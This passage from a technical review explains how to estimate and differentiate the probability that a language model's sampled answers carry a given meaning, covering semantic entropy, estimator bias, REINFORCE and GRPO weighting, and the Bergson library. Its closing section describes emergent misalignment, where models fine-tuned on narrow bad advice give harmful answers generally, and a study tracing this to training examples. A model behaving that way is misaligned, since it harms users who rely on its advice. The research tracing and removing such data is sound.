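The encoder reads each answer once, along with its question, and two answers go in the same cluster if their similarity exceeds 0.5. Comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds per question, compared with more than a second for an entailment judge. The main measure of quality was AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets wrong receives a higher uncertainty score than one it gets right. Chance is 0.5. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset, switching from the entailment judge to the trained encoder raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. Across seven uncertainty measures, the switch helped in 120 of 126 comparisons.

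These figures show that the clusters became more useful for predicting mistakes, not that they are correct. For example, raising the matching threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved AUROC from 0.724 to 0.751 for a close relative of semantic entropy that uses only the cluster sizes. But the average pair of a full sentence and a bare name scores 0.57, so it no longer matches at 0.7. It does match at 0.5, but the average pair with a changed fact scores only a little lower, at 0.45.

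There is even less evidence on how the encoder handles false claims. It learned equivalence only from correct answers, whereas attribution often concerns wrong ones. Hoche and colleagues argue that what it learned carries over to false claims, and they report a similarity of 0.98 between two sentences that both call Madrid the capital of France. This is only one example, and the two sentences use nearly the same words.

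Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, also drop the entailment model, but group the embeddings with K-medoids, a standard clustering method, instead of a fixed similarity threshold. K-medoids divides the answers into K clusters, each centred on one of the sampled answers, which serves as a readable representative. The procedure tries values of K from two to ten and rejects any division in which a cluster is too spread out. It then chooses K by weighing how compact the clusters are against how far apart they are, and stops adding clusters when the improvement levels off. On five datasets and four models, Raveendran and colleagues report results competitive with entailment clustering, with limited degradation.

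The method has two drawbacks for estimating a class probability. Unless all the embeddings are practically identical, it considers only divisions into two or more clusters, so ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris would normally end up in at least two classes. Raveendran and colleagues also choose the limit on spread that best predicts wrong answers for each model and dataset, so two models could have different standards for what counts as the same meaning.

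### Discovered classes and fixed classes

Clustering finds classes by dividing up a batch of samples. A judge can instead test whether each answer belongs to one class fixed in advance, by comparing it with a reference answer or with a written description such as "says that the capital of France is Paris". Studies often do both. Kossen and colleagues cluster answers to compute semantic entropy, then have GPT-4 judge whether long answers are correct by comparing them with the dataset's reference. Hoche and colleagues use the second method, with a language model as judge, to label their training data. They ask it whether a response matches the reference, not whether it considers the response correct. They call this a simple task for a large model but don't measure how accurately the model does it.

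Discovered classes are enough for semantic entropy, which depends only on the clusters' probabilities and not on their meanings. Attributing a claim requires a fixed class, because attribution compares the probability of the same meaning before and after a change to the training data. Suppose ten samples from the original model contain six answers meaning Paris and four meaning Lyon, and ten samples from a model retrained without some document contain five meaning Lyon, three meaning Paris and two meaning Marseille. Clustering each set of samples doesn't link the groups from one model to those from the other. Comparing the largest group from each model suggests a fall from 0.6 to 0.5, but the first figure is for Paris and the second is for Lyon. The share of Paris answers fell from 0.6 to 0.3.

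Matching the groups by number doesn't help, because the algorithm numbers them in order of appearance. If the retrained model never answers Paris, there is no Paris group, although the correct measurement is zero. Asking the judge which new group means Paris is already a comparison with a fixed reference, so it is simpler to compare each answer with that reference directly.

Testing each answer against a fixed class also removes the dependence on order. Whether "October 1998" counts as a member depends only on that answer and the reference, not on which other answers came first. The indicator 1{s ∈ C} in the definition of P_C then has a definite value for every string, provided the judge always gives the same verdict for the same string. This method also needs fewer comparisons, ten for ten answers however many meanings there are.

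Clustering is still useful at the start, when nobody knows which claims a model makes. A researcher can cluster the original model's samples, pick the claim of interest and write it down. From then on, the question, the reference or description, the judge, its prompt and its threshold must stay the same for every model in the comparison.

The choice of membership rule can greatly change the measured probability of a meaning, even when it makes no difference to a study of uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, a rule that agreed with human judgement 96 per cent of the time on TriviaQA. This rule counted 50.6 per cent of the largest model's answers as correct, while requiring an exact match counted only 39.4 per cent. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.828 under both rules.

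Farquhar and colleagues warn that fixed reference answers miss the flexibility of real conversation. A written description of the meaning can recover some of that flexibility by specifying how much detail matters. If the reference is "1 October 1998", bidirectional entailment excludes an answer that gives only the year. A description such as "gives 1998 as the year, with or without the day" includes both the full date and the year alone. Someone tracing where a model learned the exact date would need the narrower class.

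## Estimating the probability and its gradient from samples

A fixed membership rule labels each sampled completion as inside or outside the class C. Attribution requires estimating P_C and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters from a batch of these labeled completions. Only the gradient enters the influence formula, but a researcher also needs the value of P_C to know how common the claim is and to choose the scale on which to measure it.

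### Estimating the value

The simplest estimate of P_C is k/n, where k is the number of the n independent samples that fall in C. Its expected value is P_C, so it is unbiased, however long the answers are and however many wordings the class has. It is noisy, with a standard deviation of √(P_C(1 − P_C)/n). At P_C = 0.55, that is 0.16 for ten samples and 0.05 for a hundred.

P_C is the average of the indicator in its definition, so it can be estimated by sampling, and ten samples are enough for an unbiased but rough estimate. Kuhn and colleagues call it intractable to estimate the total probability of every way of giving the correct answer, unlike entropy, which they say suits sampling because it is an average. Listing all the wordings is intractable, but sampling doesn't require it.

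The share doesn't use the exact probability that the model gives for every string it produces. A second estimate adds up the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings in C. This sum is a lower bound on P_C, because including the strings that the samples missed could only increase it. Each string is counted once, since a string with probability 0.30 that turns up twice would otherwise add 0.60. In the France example, the three Paris strings have probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. A string of probability p appears at least once in ten samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so the sum is 0.48 on average, while the true value is 0.55.

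The bound is nearly useless for long answers. Suppose a class with P_C = 0.5 consists of 10,000 equally likely sentences. Each has a probability of 0.00005, so the probabilities of ten samples from the class add up to at most 0.0005.

Aichberger and colleagues compared the two approaches on an artificial distribution of four strings in two classes, which had probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. Over 200 runs, the likelihood-based estimate was more biased than the share of samples in each class when there were few samples, but its variance shrank much faster. They advise using the likelihood-based estimate only when the samples include strings of very high probability, which is often the case for one-word answers but rarely for full sentences.

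A third estimate rescales the sampled likelihoods so that they add up to one. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, describe semantic entropy this way: divide each sampled string's likelihood by the sum over all n samples, then add the results within each cluster. This fixes the total but can badly distort the proportions. Suppose C has 1,000 wordings with probability 0.0005 each, and a rival meaning has a single wording with probability 0.5. The true P_C is 0.5. A typical batch of ten has five samples from each meaning, so the share is 0.5, while the normalised estimate is

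(5 × 0.0005) / (5 × 0.0005 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.001.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct the estimate. Each string contributes its likelihood times the number of times it appears, and in the long run that number is proportional to its likelihood, so each string is weighted by the square of its probability. Removing duplicates would make the estimate converge to the right value, but only once the samples had covered most of the thousand wordings.

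Some work on semantic entropy also replaces a string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The resulting scores are not probabilities. For example, Aichberger and colleagues list six answers, each with a different date, to a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The answers' length-normalised scores range from 0.79 down to 0.52 and add up to 3.7, but the probabilities of six different answers can't add up to more than 1.

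The share is the safest default for attribution. The likelihood sum is a useful check when answers are only a few tokens long, because a sum well above the share means that the batch contained too few answers with the meaning by chance, or that the sampler wasn't drawing from the model's own distribution.

### The entropy estimator

Kuhn and colleagues estimate semantic entropy by averaging −log P_c over the clusters in the samples, counting each cluster once. This estimator is biased, although they state that it is unbiased. In their own example, Paris has probability 0.9, London has 0.1 and the semantic entropy is 0.33. Suppose we draw ten samples and know both probabilities exactly, which favours the estimator. If the samples include both cities, the estimate is (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20. If all ten mean Paris, which happens 35 per cent of the time, it is 0.105. The average over batches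 is 0.82, two and a half times the true value. With more samples, the average rises towards 1.20 because London is almost certain to appear.

Aichberger and colleagues explain that the formula is wrong because it assumes each term comes from a random draw of a meaning, and a list of the clusters found isn't a random draw. Averaging over the samples instead, so that Paris counts about nine times as often as London, gives 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33.

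That version still needs the class probabilities, which a researcher has to estimate. Aichberger and colleagues put the estimates directly into the definition of entropy. Their correction removes the worst error, but the result is still too low on average if the estimates are sample shares. *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* describes this as a systematic underestimate. Entropy is concave, so noise in the shares lowers it on average. In the Paris and London case, ten samples give 0.27 on average instead of 0.33. The usual correction adds (M − 1)/(2n) for M classes and n samples, here 0.05, but for free text nobody knows M.

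Entropy has an unbiased estimator, but Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, show that it requires being able to keep sampling for as long as necessary. One such scheme draws an answer, then keeps drawing until the same meaning comes up again. If that takes N further draws, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), or zero when N = 1, and its average is the entropy. The average number of further draws equals the number of possible meanings, which may have no practical limit for a language model.

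Aichberger and colleagues report that the correction made semantic entropy much better at predicting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences. The AUROC for four models rose from between 0.41 and 0.51, about chance, to between 0.78 and 0.90. On CoQA and TriviaQA it rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. The paper also kept the likelihood weighting and took the logarithm before normalising because this improved the results, so its score is partly tuned to predict mistakes rather than to estimate the entropy.

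### Differentiating a yes-or-no verdict

Differentiating the estimate k/n directly doesn't work, because the judge reads finished text. A tiny change to one parameter leaves the ten sampled strings and their verdicts unchanged, so the share stays at 0.6. A larger change might flip one sampled token and make the share jump to 0.5 or 0.7, where it has no gradient at the jump. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs into the same obstacle in tracing the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents to training records, and calls sampling "stochastic and non-differentiable".

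The parameters do smoothly change the probability of drawing each string. Write g(s) for the gradient of log p(s | x), which is the query gradient for the single string s. Whether s belongs to C doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient of P_C is

∇P_C = Σ_s 1{s ∈ C} ∇p(s | x).

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p(s | x) = p(s | x) g(s), so

∇P_C = Σ_s p(s | x) 1{s ∈ C} g(s) = E[1{s ∈ C} g(s)],

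where E is the average over completions sampled from the model. This is the *score-function gradient*, also called REINFORCE after Williams's 1992 algorithm. It needs only samples, their verdicts and their log-probability gradients, and the judge can be any program at all, since nothing has to differentiate it.

Dividing by P_C gives the gradient of the logarithm:

∇log P_C = ∇P_C / P_C = E[g(s) | s ∈ C].

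This is the average of the single-string query gradients over the wordings in the class, weighted by how often the model uses each one. In the France example, "Paris" gets 45 per cent of the weight, "It's Paris" 36 per cent and "The capital is Paris" 18 per cent. When a class has only a few short wordings and the samples include them all, a researcher can differentiate the sum of their probabilities directly instead of sampling, which gives the exact gradient of that sum, 0.25 g₁ + 0.20 g₂ + 0.10 g₃.

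### Baselines and the log-odds

The probabilities of all completions add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. It follows that E[g(s)] = 0. Subtracting a constant b from every verdict therefore leaves the average unchanged:

∇P_C = E[(1{s ∈ C} − b) g(s)].

The constant b is a *baseline*, used to reduce noise. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and P_C = 0.55, and g(s) is 0.45 for every string in C and −0.55 for every other string. These values average to zero, as they must. The true gradient is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Without a baseline, a sample contributes 0.45 if it is in C and 0 if it isn't, with a variance of 0.050. With b = 0.55, it contributes 0.2025 or 0.3025, with a variance of 0.0025. Without the baseline, reducing the variance of the estimate this much would take about twenty times as many samples.

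*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes the expected reward, here P_C, as the baseline that minimises the variance. That is a good rule of thumb but not exactly true. In the example, b = 0.45 makes both contributions equal to 0.2475 and leaves no variance. In a real model the variance falls by less, because g(s) also varies among the wordings within a class, and a baseline doesn't remove that variation.

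The log-odds have the neatest gradient. Since E[g] = 0, the averages of g inside and outside the class must balance: P_C E[g | in C] + (1 − P_C) E[g | not in C] = 0. The gradient of log(P_C / (1 − P_C)) is ∇P_C divided by P_C(1 − P_C), or E[g | in C] / (1 − P_C). Substituting the balance condition gives

∇log-odds = E[g | in C] − E[g | not in C].

So the query gradient for the log-odds is the mean gradient of the answers that make the claim minus the mean gradient of the answers that don't. Anything the two groups have in common, such as answering in full sentences, cancels out. When a batch contains both kinds of answer, the difference between the two sample means is also unbiased, because, given the verdicts, the samples in each group are independent draws from the model's distribution over that kind of answer.

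Semantic entropy fits the same scheme. Its gradient is

∇SE = −Σ_c log P_c ∇P_c = E[(−log P_c(s) − SE) g(s)],

where c(s) is the class of s and SE is the baseline. Answers with a rarer meaning than average get a positive weight, and common answers get a negative one. If ten samples contain six Paris, three Lyon and one Marseille answer, the estimated entropy is 0.90 and the weights are −0.39, +0.31 and +1.40. The lone Marseille answer counts for more than three Paris answers together, so this gradient is very sensitive to rare samples. The weights also inherit the errors in the estimated class probabilities.

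### Ten samples with six in the class

Suppose that six of ten sampled answers belong to C. The group mean is 0.6, and using it as the baseline gives every answer in C a weight of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and every other answer a weight of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The weights add up to zero. The gradient estimate is

(1/10) × (0.4 × the sum of g inside C − 0.6 × the sum of g outside C),

which equals 0.24 times the difference between the two means. In general the factor is (k/n)(1 − k/n).

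Because the group mean includes the very sample it adjusts, this estimate is slightly too small. Let rᵢ be the verdict on sample i, 1 or 0. The weight on sample i is rᵢ minus the group mean, which splits into two parts:

((n − 1)/n) rᵢ − (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

The second part involves only the other samples, which are independent of sample i, so multiplying it by g(sᵢ) gives zero on average. The first part gives (n − 1)/n times the true gradient. With ten samples the expected estimate is 90 per cent of ∇P_C, and with two it is half. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this shrinkage. Equivalently, each sample can have its own baseline, the mean of the other nine, which changes the weights to +0.44 and −0.67. Mishra and colleagues credit this leave-one-out baseline to Ahmadian and colleagues (2024). The shrinkage multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so it can't change the ranking of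 documents for a single prompt, but it matters when a study averages over prompts with different numbers of samples.

For these ten answers, the weights for the different measurements are as follows:

| Gradient of | Weight on each of the six in C | Weight on each of the four others |
|---|---|---|
| P_C (corrected) | +0.044 | −0.067 |
| log P_C (centred) | +0.067 | −0.100 |
| Log-odds | +0.167 | −0.250 |

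Every row is a multiple of the others, so on one prompt all three rank the documents identically.

When all ten answers agree, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. At P_C = 0.9 this happens in 35 per cent of batches of ten. This is a problem for attribution because a researcher may well want to explain a false belief that the model states every time. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, when a model's sampled answers all mean the same thing, the shared answer is wrong nearly half the time.

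When all ten sampled answers fall in the class, the baseline makes the estimated gradient of P_C zero. These zeros are valid if the measurement is P_C itself, because they average out with the batches that contain an answer outside the class, and the true gradient is small anyway when P_C is near 1. The log-odds give prompts with P_C near 1 a lot of weight, but their gradient can't be estimated without at least one answer outside the class. Dropping the prompts that lack one would leave out the model's most settled beliefs. Removing the baseline makes the estimate nonzero, but when P_C is near 1, the average of ten gradients is mostly noise around a true value close to zero.

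### Weights from reinforcement learning

The same arithmetic appears in *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each answer, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Mishra and colleagues show that GRPO's core is REINFORCE with the group mean as a baseline. With scores of 0 and 1, their formula gives the weights +0.4 and −0.6 in the ten-sample case. GRPO also clips its updates and penalises drift from a reference model, but attribution can leave out both steps because it makes no updates.

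The standard form of GRPO makes two further divisions, which matter to anyone who reuses GRPO code for attribution. The first divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example that is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, so the weights become +0.82 and −1.22. On a single prompt this only changes the scale, but across several prompts it changes what is measured, because the factor in front of the difference of means goes from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers in C. Suppose one prompt has six of ten answers in C and another has one of ten. On the scale of P_C, the first prompt's difference gets 2.7 times the weight of the second's (0.24 against 0.09). After the division it gets 1.6 times the weight, and on the log-odds scale the two count equally. The division therefore gives roughly the gradient of 2 arcsin √P_C, a scale halfway between P_C and the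 log-odds.

GRPO also divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, and this does change the ranking on a single prompt. A two-token answer now has ten times the weight per token of a twenty-token answer. Since (1{s ∈ C} − b)/T is a function of the string s, where T is its length, the score-function identity still applies, but to a different quantity:

E[((1{s ∈ C} − b)/T) g(s)] = ∇E[(1{s ∈ C} − b)/T].

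With b = 0.6, a wrong answer of two tokens adds −0.3 to that average, and a wrong answer of twenty tokens adds −0.03. A training document that makes the model's wrong answers longer will therefore score well even if it leaves P_C unchanged. The baseline also now biases the gradient estimate, because it adds a term that rewards longer answers in general.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, drops both divisions. This leaves the centred weight times the full log-probability, whose gradient is the estimator of ∇P_C up to a constant factor. Dr. GRPO is therefore the version suited to a class probability.

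Both methods give every token in an answer the same weight, because the answer is judged only when complete and that one judgment multiplies all of g(s), which is a sum over tokens. Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, since filler words get as much credit as the step that made the answer right. Here it adds noise but doesn't make the estimate wrong on average. Suppose that a model begins "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris" or "Lyon" in the same proportions as in all its other answers. The opening words get positive weight when "Paris" follows and negative weight when "Lyon" follows, and on average these cancel. If this opening leads to "Paris" more often than other openings do, its average weight is positive, as it should be, because making the opening more likely would raise P_C. A separate baseline for each token, equal to the chance of ending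 in C given the text so far, would remove much of the noise, but estimating it takes extra samples from every point in every answer.

### How many samples

If the gradients vary about equally inside and outside the class, the variance of the log-odds estimate is proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k). This sum is 0.42 when the two groups have six and four samples, 1.11 when they have one and nine, and 0.008 when they have 300 and 200. The variance depends more on the size of the smaller group than on the total number of samples.

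The noise carries over to the document scores, which are linear in the query gradient. With the log-odds, a document's score is its average influence on the answers in C minus its average influence on the others. Ten answers may be enough for a document that strongly favours one city over the other, but they can easily misrank documents whose true scores are close together, as most will be in a corpus of millions. A quick check is to split the samples in half, compute a gradient from each half and compare the resulting document rankings.

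Kuhn and colleagues find that fewer than 20 samples are often enough for semantic entropy to predict mistakes. That task only requires telling questions the model is confident about from those it is uncertain about, so the number doesn't carry over to gradients. Mishra and colleagues offer more relevant, though indirect, evidence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on school maths problems and recorded each answer's contribution to the gradient in selected layers. For groups of two, four and eight answers, the contributions had an *effective rank* of about 2, so they lay mostly along two directions. If differences in wording had dominated, the rank should have grown with the group. Larger groups still sped up learning, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to better estimates of those directions. The answers were long solutions to problems with one right answer, and the effective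 rank describes only how the contributions are spread, so the result is at best encouraging for short factual claims.

Measuring a change in P_C takes far more samples than getting a rough estimate of its gradient. Distinguishing P_C = 0.55 from P_C = 0.50 by two standard errors takes about 800 samples from each model.

### Rare meanings

If 5 per cent of the model's answers contain a claim, the probability that none of ten samples will contain it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The estimated share is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and there is no gradient. It takes 59 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the claim at least once, and about 400 on average to collect twenty examples. If the claim appears in only one answer in a thousand, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 samples. Aichberger and colleagues report typical sample sizes from the low tens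 to a few hundred. Leaving out prompts that yield no examples also skews the average across prompts towards those on which the claim is common.

*Importance sampling* is the standard remedy. It draws completions from a different distribution q, in which the rare class is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each completion with p/q:

P_C ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ 1{sᵢ ∈ C} p(sᵢ | x) / q(sᵢ | x).

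The gradient estimate uses the same weights. To study how often a model calls caciocavallo Canadian, for example, a researcher could put a sentence hinting at Canada before the question, sample answers, and compute the probability of each answer with and without the hint. Suppose the hint raises the class probability from 0.05 to 0.5 by making every wording in the class ten times more likely. Each answer in the class then gets a weight of 0.1. With ten samples, about one batch in a thousand misses the class, and the standard deviation of the estimated class probability falls from 0.069 to 0.016.

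Real weights are less even. Each weight is a product of ratios, one per token, so an answer of fifty tokens that are each 1.1 times as likely under p as under q has a weight of about 117 and can dominate the estimate. Also, q must be able to produce every string in C, because reweighting cannot account for strings that q never produces.

Aichberger and colleagues use importance sampling in a method that steers the language model towards answers with different meanings. It starts from one complete answer, such as "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity". The entailment model compares this answer with itself, and the method works out how each word would have to change for the output to become "contradiction". It then ranks word replacements by three scores: how much the original word matters to the meaning, how well the new word would change that meaning, and how probable the new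 word is under the language model at that point. Replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" scores high, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" scores low. The method makes the highest-ranked replacement, discards the rest of the sentence and lets the language model finish it. Each further answer uses the next replacement in the ranking.

Ten answers from this method contained 74 per cent more meanings than ten ordinary samples on CoQA, and generating them took 15 to 33 per cent less computation, depending on the dataset. The method improved the prediction of mistakes mostly on TruthfulQA, where the smallest model's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.92. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less.

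The method's weights are a serious problem for estimating P_C. Aichberger and colleagues set p/q equal to the model's probability for the inserted word, which assumes that the position of the replacement is certain for a given answer. They call this a strong assumption that needs further investigation. If the first answer is "Paris" and the method inserts "Lyon" at the start, it can only produce strings that begin with "Lyon", so it can never produce "It's Lyon", and no weight can correct for that. The later answers also come from different replacements, so they aren't repeated draws from one distribution. The method is good at finding which meanings a model can produce, but measuring how often the model produces them still requires ordinary samples or a q with known probabilities.

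### Samples from a different distribution

Importance sampling changes the sampling distribution deliberately, but many sampling setups change it by default. Kuhn and colleagues require samples from the model's own distribution, yet they get their best results at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens it. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the squares to sum to one, which favours meanings with a single dominant wording. Suppose a claim has ten wordings with probability 0.06 each, a rival claim has one wording with probability 0.40, and the first token determines which wording the model produces. The claim's true probability is 0.60, but at temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.16) = 0.18.

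Truncated sampling, which removes the least likely tokens at each step, does something similar. In the France example, a sampler that keeps only the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 0.5 would keep "Lyon" and "Paris" and never begin an answer with "It's" or "The", so the share of Paris answers would be 0.45 instead of 0.55. Reusing an answer from another procedure also causes a mismatch. Aichberger and colleagues produce the first of their ten answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable string. If that answer is always "Lyon", the expected share of Paris answers among the ten is 0.495. This may be harmless when the goal is to predict mistakes, but it distorts an estimate of P_C.

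Sampling from the sharpened distribution distorts the gradient more than the value. If the code still differentiates the ordinary log-probability, the average of g is no longer zero, so the baseline adds a bias, and in general the result isn't the gradient of either version of P_C. To be consistent, a researcher can sample at temperature 1 with no truncation and differentiate the ordinary log-probability, which gives the gradient of P_C as defined. Or, if users run the model at temperature 0.5, the researcher can sample at that temperature and differentiate the log-probability under the sharpened distribution. Importance weights can convert samples from one temperature to another, but they can't undo truncation, because the removed strings never appear in the samples. For the truncated France example, the reweighted estimate would be 0.25, the probability of the one Paris wording that wasn't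 removed.

### The cost of one query gradient

None of this requires a separate gradient for each sample. The researcher fixes the samples and their weights wᵢ and computes

Σᵢ wᵢ log p(sᵢ | x; θ),

then runs one backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient for all parameters at once. The result is a single vector of the same size as the query gradient for one string. For ten answers of twenty tokens, the pass covers 200 tokens of completion plus ten copies of the prompt. If the batch doesn't fit in memory, several smaller passes can add to the same vector. Sampling the answers and judging them comes on top, but the cost of comparing the vector with millions of training documents stays the same.

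*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) computes a reference gradient in much the same way. It averages the loss over a set of human-preferred answers, runs one backward pass, and scores each training episode by the dot product of its gradient with the reference gradient. Hu and colleagues weight the log-probability of each action by how much better it was than expected, which brings their target closer to the class probability. Neither study measures the probability of a meaning, but both show that one gradient from many weighted examples can serve as the target of attribution.

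Running two backward passes, one for the answers in C and one for the rest, is often worth the extra compute. The separate passes give the mean gradient of each group, and a researcher can combine these into the query gradient for P_C, its logarithm or the log-odds without running the model again.

The gradient of the weighted sum estimates ∇P_C at the parameters that produced the samples, but not after a large change in the parameters. The sum's value doesn't estimate P_C. Methods such as TracIn, which use many saved versions of a model, therefore need new samples or new importance weights for each version. Hu and colleagues draw new samples from the current model at the start of each training round and attribute only the changes within that round.

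## Ranking training documents from judged samples

The judged samples yield one vector, the query gradient for P_C, which the influence formula uses to score every training document. As of autumn 2026, no published study appears to have done this for a class defined by an entailment test. In the closest studies, a language model instead rates each sampled answer for a behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, and the researchers use the same procedure to trace the average rating back to the training data.

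### Neighbouring methods

Sindlinger and colleagues compute a document's influence on a true statement, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and on the same statement with a wrong entity filled in. They then rank documents by the difference. This difference has the same form as the log-odds gradient, except that one fixed string represents each group of answers.

Other methods use the model's internal activations instead of a string. *Concept Influence* attributes behaviours this way. Its fast approximations, which include simple linear probes, run over 20 times faster than gradient-based methods and stay competitive when the training and evaluation topics are close. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, compare the change in a model's activations on test prompts with the change on each training example. They traced a harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo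 2 to part of its preference data and confirmed the link by retraining. These methods don't estimate how often the model gives a particular answer.

Developers often pick instruction-tuning examples that lower the loss on a validation set, but the loss can be a poor guide to what they care about, such as how often generated code passes its tests. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues) replaces the loss gradient with a policy gradient, which is another name for the score-function estimate. The method works with any metric that can grade a finished answer, and a reward model can supply the grades when no reference answers exist. Models trained on the selected subsets often beat models trained on the full dataset. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) calls for more research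 of this kind. A same-meaning verdict is a grade with only two values, so P_C is a special case of the average grade that NICE tries to raise.

### Expected return as a target function

Reinforcement learning offers the clearest precedent. An agent follows a *policy* π_θ, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and collects a total reward R(τ) over a sequence of actions τ. Hu and colleagues wanted to know which training records make an agent better at collecting reward. The ideal target function for this is the expected return:

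J(θ) = E[R(τ)], averaged over sequences τ that the policy produces.

If τ is a completion and R is 1 when the completion falls in C and 0 otherwise, J is exactly P_C.

Hu and colleagues didn't use J directly. The sequences depend on the policy, so there is no fixed validation set, and raw returns vary so much that the influence estimates would be noisy. They substitute

f(θ) = E[log π_θ(a | s) · Â(s, a)],

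where a is an action, s here is a state, and the average runs over actions from a frozen copy of the policy. Â is the estimated *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than expected. The frozen copy is the agent at the start of the current training round, so the records it collected for training also serve as the evaluation set. A record's score is the sum, over the update steps that used it, of the dot products between its training gradient and the gradient of f.

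Attribution is easier in one respect for language models, because the pretraining corpus doesn't depend on the model's outputs. By contrast, an agent's actions determine what data it trains on next, so Hu and colleagues attribute only within one round.

In FrozenLake, a small grid game, many of the records with the most harmful scores were poor moves with a high estimated advantage, or good moves with a negative one. Hu and colleagues checked the estimates by simulating many continuations from the same state and found that a large share had the wrong sign. Removing harmful records in each round let agents learn from less experience and reach higher returns, and the same filter helped in training language models on human feedback. These results show that a target built from weighted samples can pick out records that are bad by an independent standard, though the records were game moves or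 model outputs from the current round, not documents.

### The recipe in Bergson

Quirke and colleagues offer a recipe for language models in Bergson, the attribution library from the research group EleutherAI. They intend it for behaviours that a person can recognise in an answer but can't express as a differentiable loss:

1. Write a prompt that tends to bring out the behaviour, and sample several completions.
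2. Ask a language model to score each completion for how strongly it shows the behaviour.
3. Add the scores as a column in the dataset of completions.
4. Compute the gradient of a GRPO-type loss, which weights each completion by its score relative to the group.
5. Compare the training examples with that gradient.

Steps 4 and 5 take two commands. According to Bergson's *Gradient Collection* page, the first collects the gradients and needs only the name of the column that holds the scores. It can combine the gradients into one mean or summed vector. The second command computes each training example's gradient, compares it with the stored vector and then discards the gradient, so it uses little disk space even for a very large corpus. A researcher who expects many queries can store the training gradients instead.

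Bergson uses the Dr. GRPO weighting, the variant that suits a class probability, but it drops completions that have no score. Suppose a same-meaning judge accepts five answers out of ten, rejects three and returns no score for two. The group mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the gradient describes the probability of the class among the answers the judge scored. Scoring the other two as 0 gives a mean of 0.5, which matches the definition of P_C if those answers don't clearly express the meaning.

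Bergson can also scale gradients to unit length, but this must happen after the weighted gradients are combined. Scaling each completion's weighted gradient first keeps only the sign of its weight, so weights of +0.4 on six answers and −0.6 on four become +1 and −1. The weights then no longer add up to zero, and the query includes whatever the ten answers have in common.

A GRPO-type loss has a minus sign that cancels the one in the influence formula, so a positive dot product means the document raises P_C.

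### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained on insecure code or wrong medical advice may give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have comparable effects, so extra training alone isn't the cause. One explanation is that the model already represents a harmful persona from earlier training, and strengthening that persona lowers the loss on the bad examples.

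The behaviour suits attribution from judged samples because it has no fixed wording. A harmful answer about a pan of burning oil and one about ruling the world may share no phrase, so no single string can represent both.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked which bad examples do the most to cause the effect. They used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. Each has 6,000 examples, of which they trained on 5,900 and held out 100. Most of their experiments fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for one pass over the data. They trained only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added parameters, and left the original weights fixed. The attribution needed gradients only for the adapter. The procedure was as follows:

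1. They put 44 questions to the fine-tuned model and sampled ten completions for each, 440 in all.
2. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, rated each completion from 0 (totally misaligned with human values) to 9 (totally aligned). They averaged the possible ratings by the judge's probability for each, so a score can be fractional.
3. They subtracted each question's mean score from its ten scores and used the results as weights on the gradients of the completions.
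4. They compared the resulting query gradient with the loss gradient of every training example.
5. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, repeated the fine-tuning, and measured the new model's misalignment rate, the share of completions rated below 3. Each experiment used four initialisations and three data orders, for twelve runs.

If six completions to one question score 8 and four score 1, the mean is 5.2, so each aligned completion gets a weight of +2.8 and each misaligned one −4.2. Reversing the signs gives the gradient for misalignment. Subtracting the mean cancels out features that all the answers share, such as giving advice or being in English.

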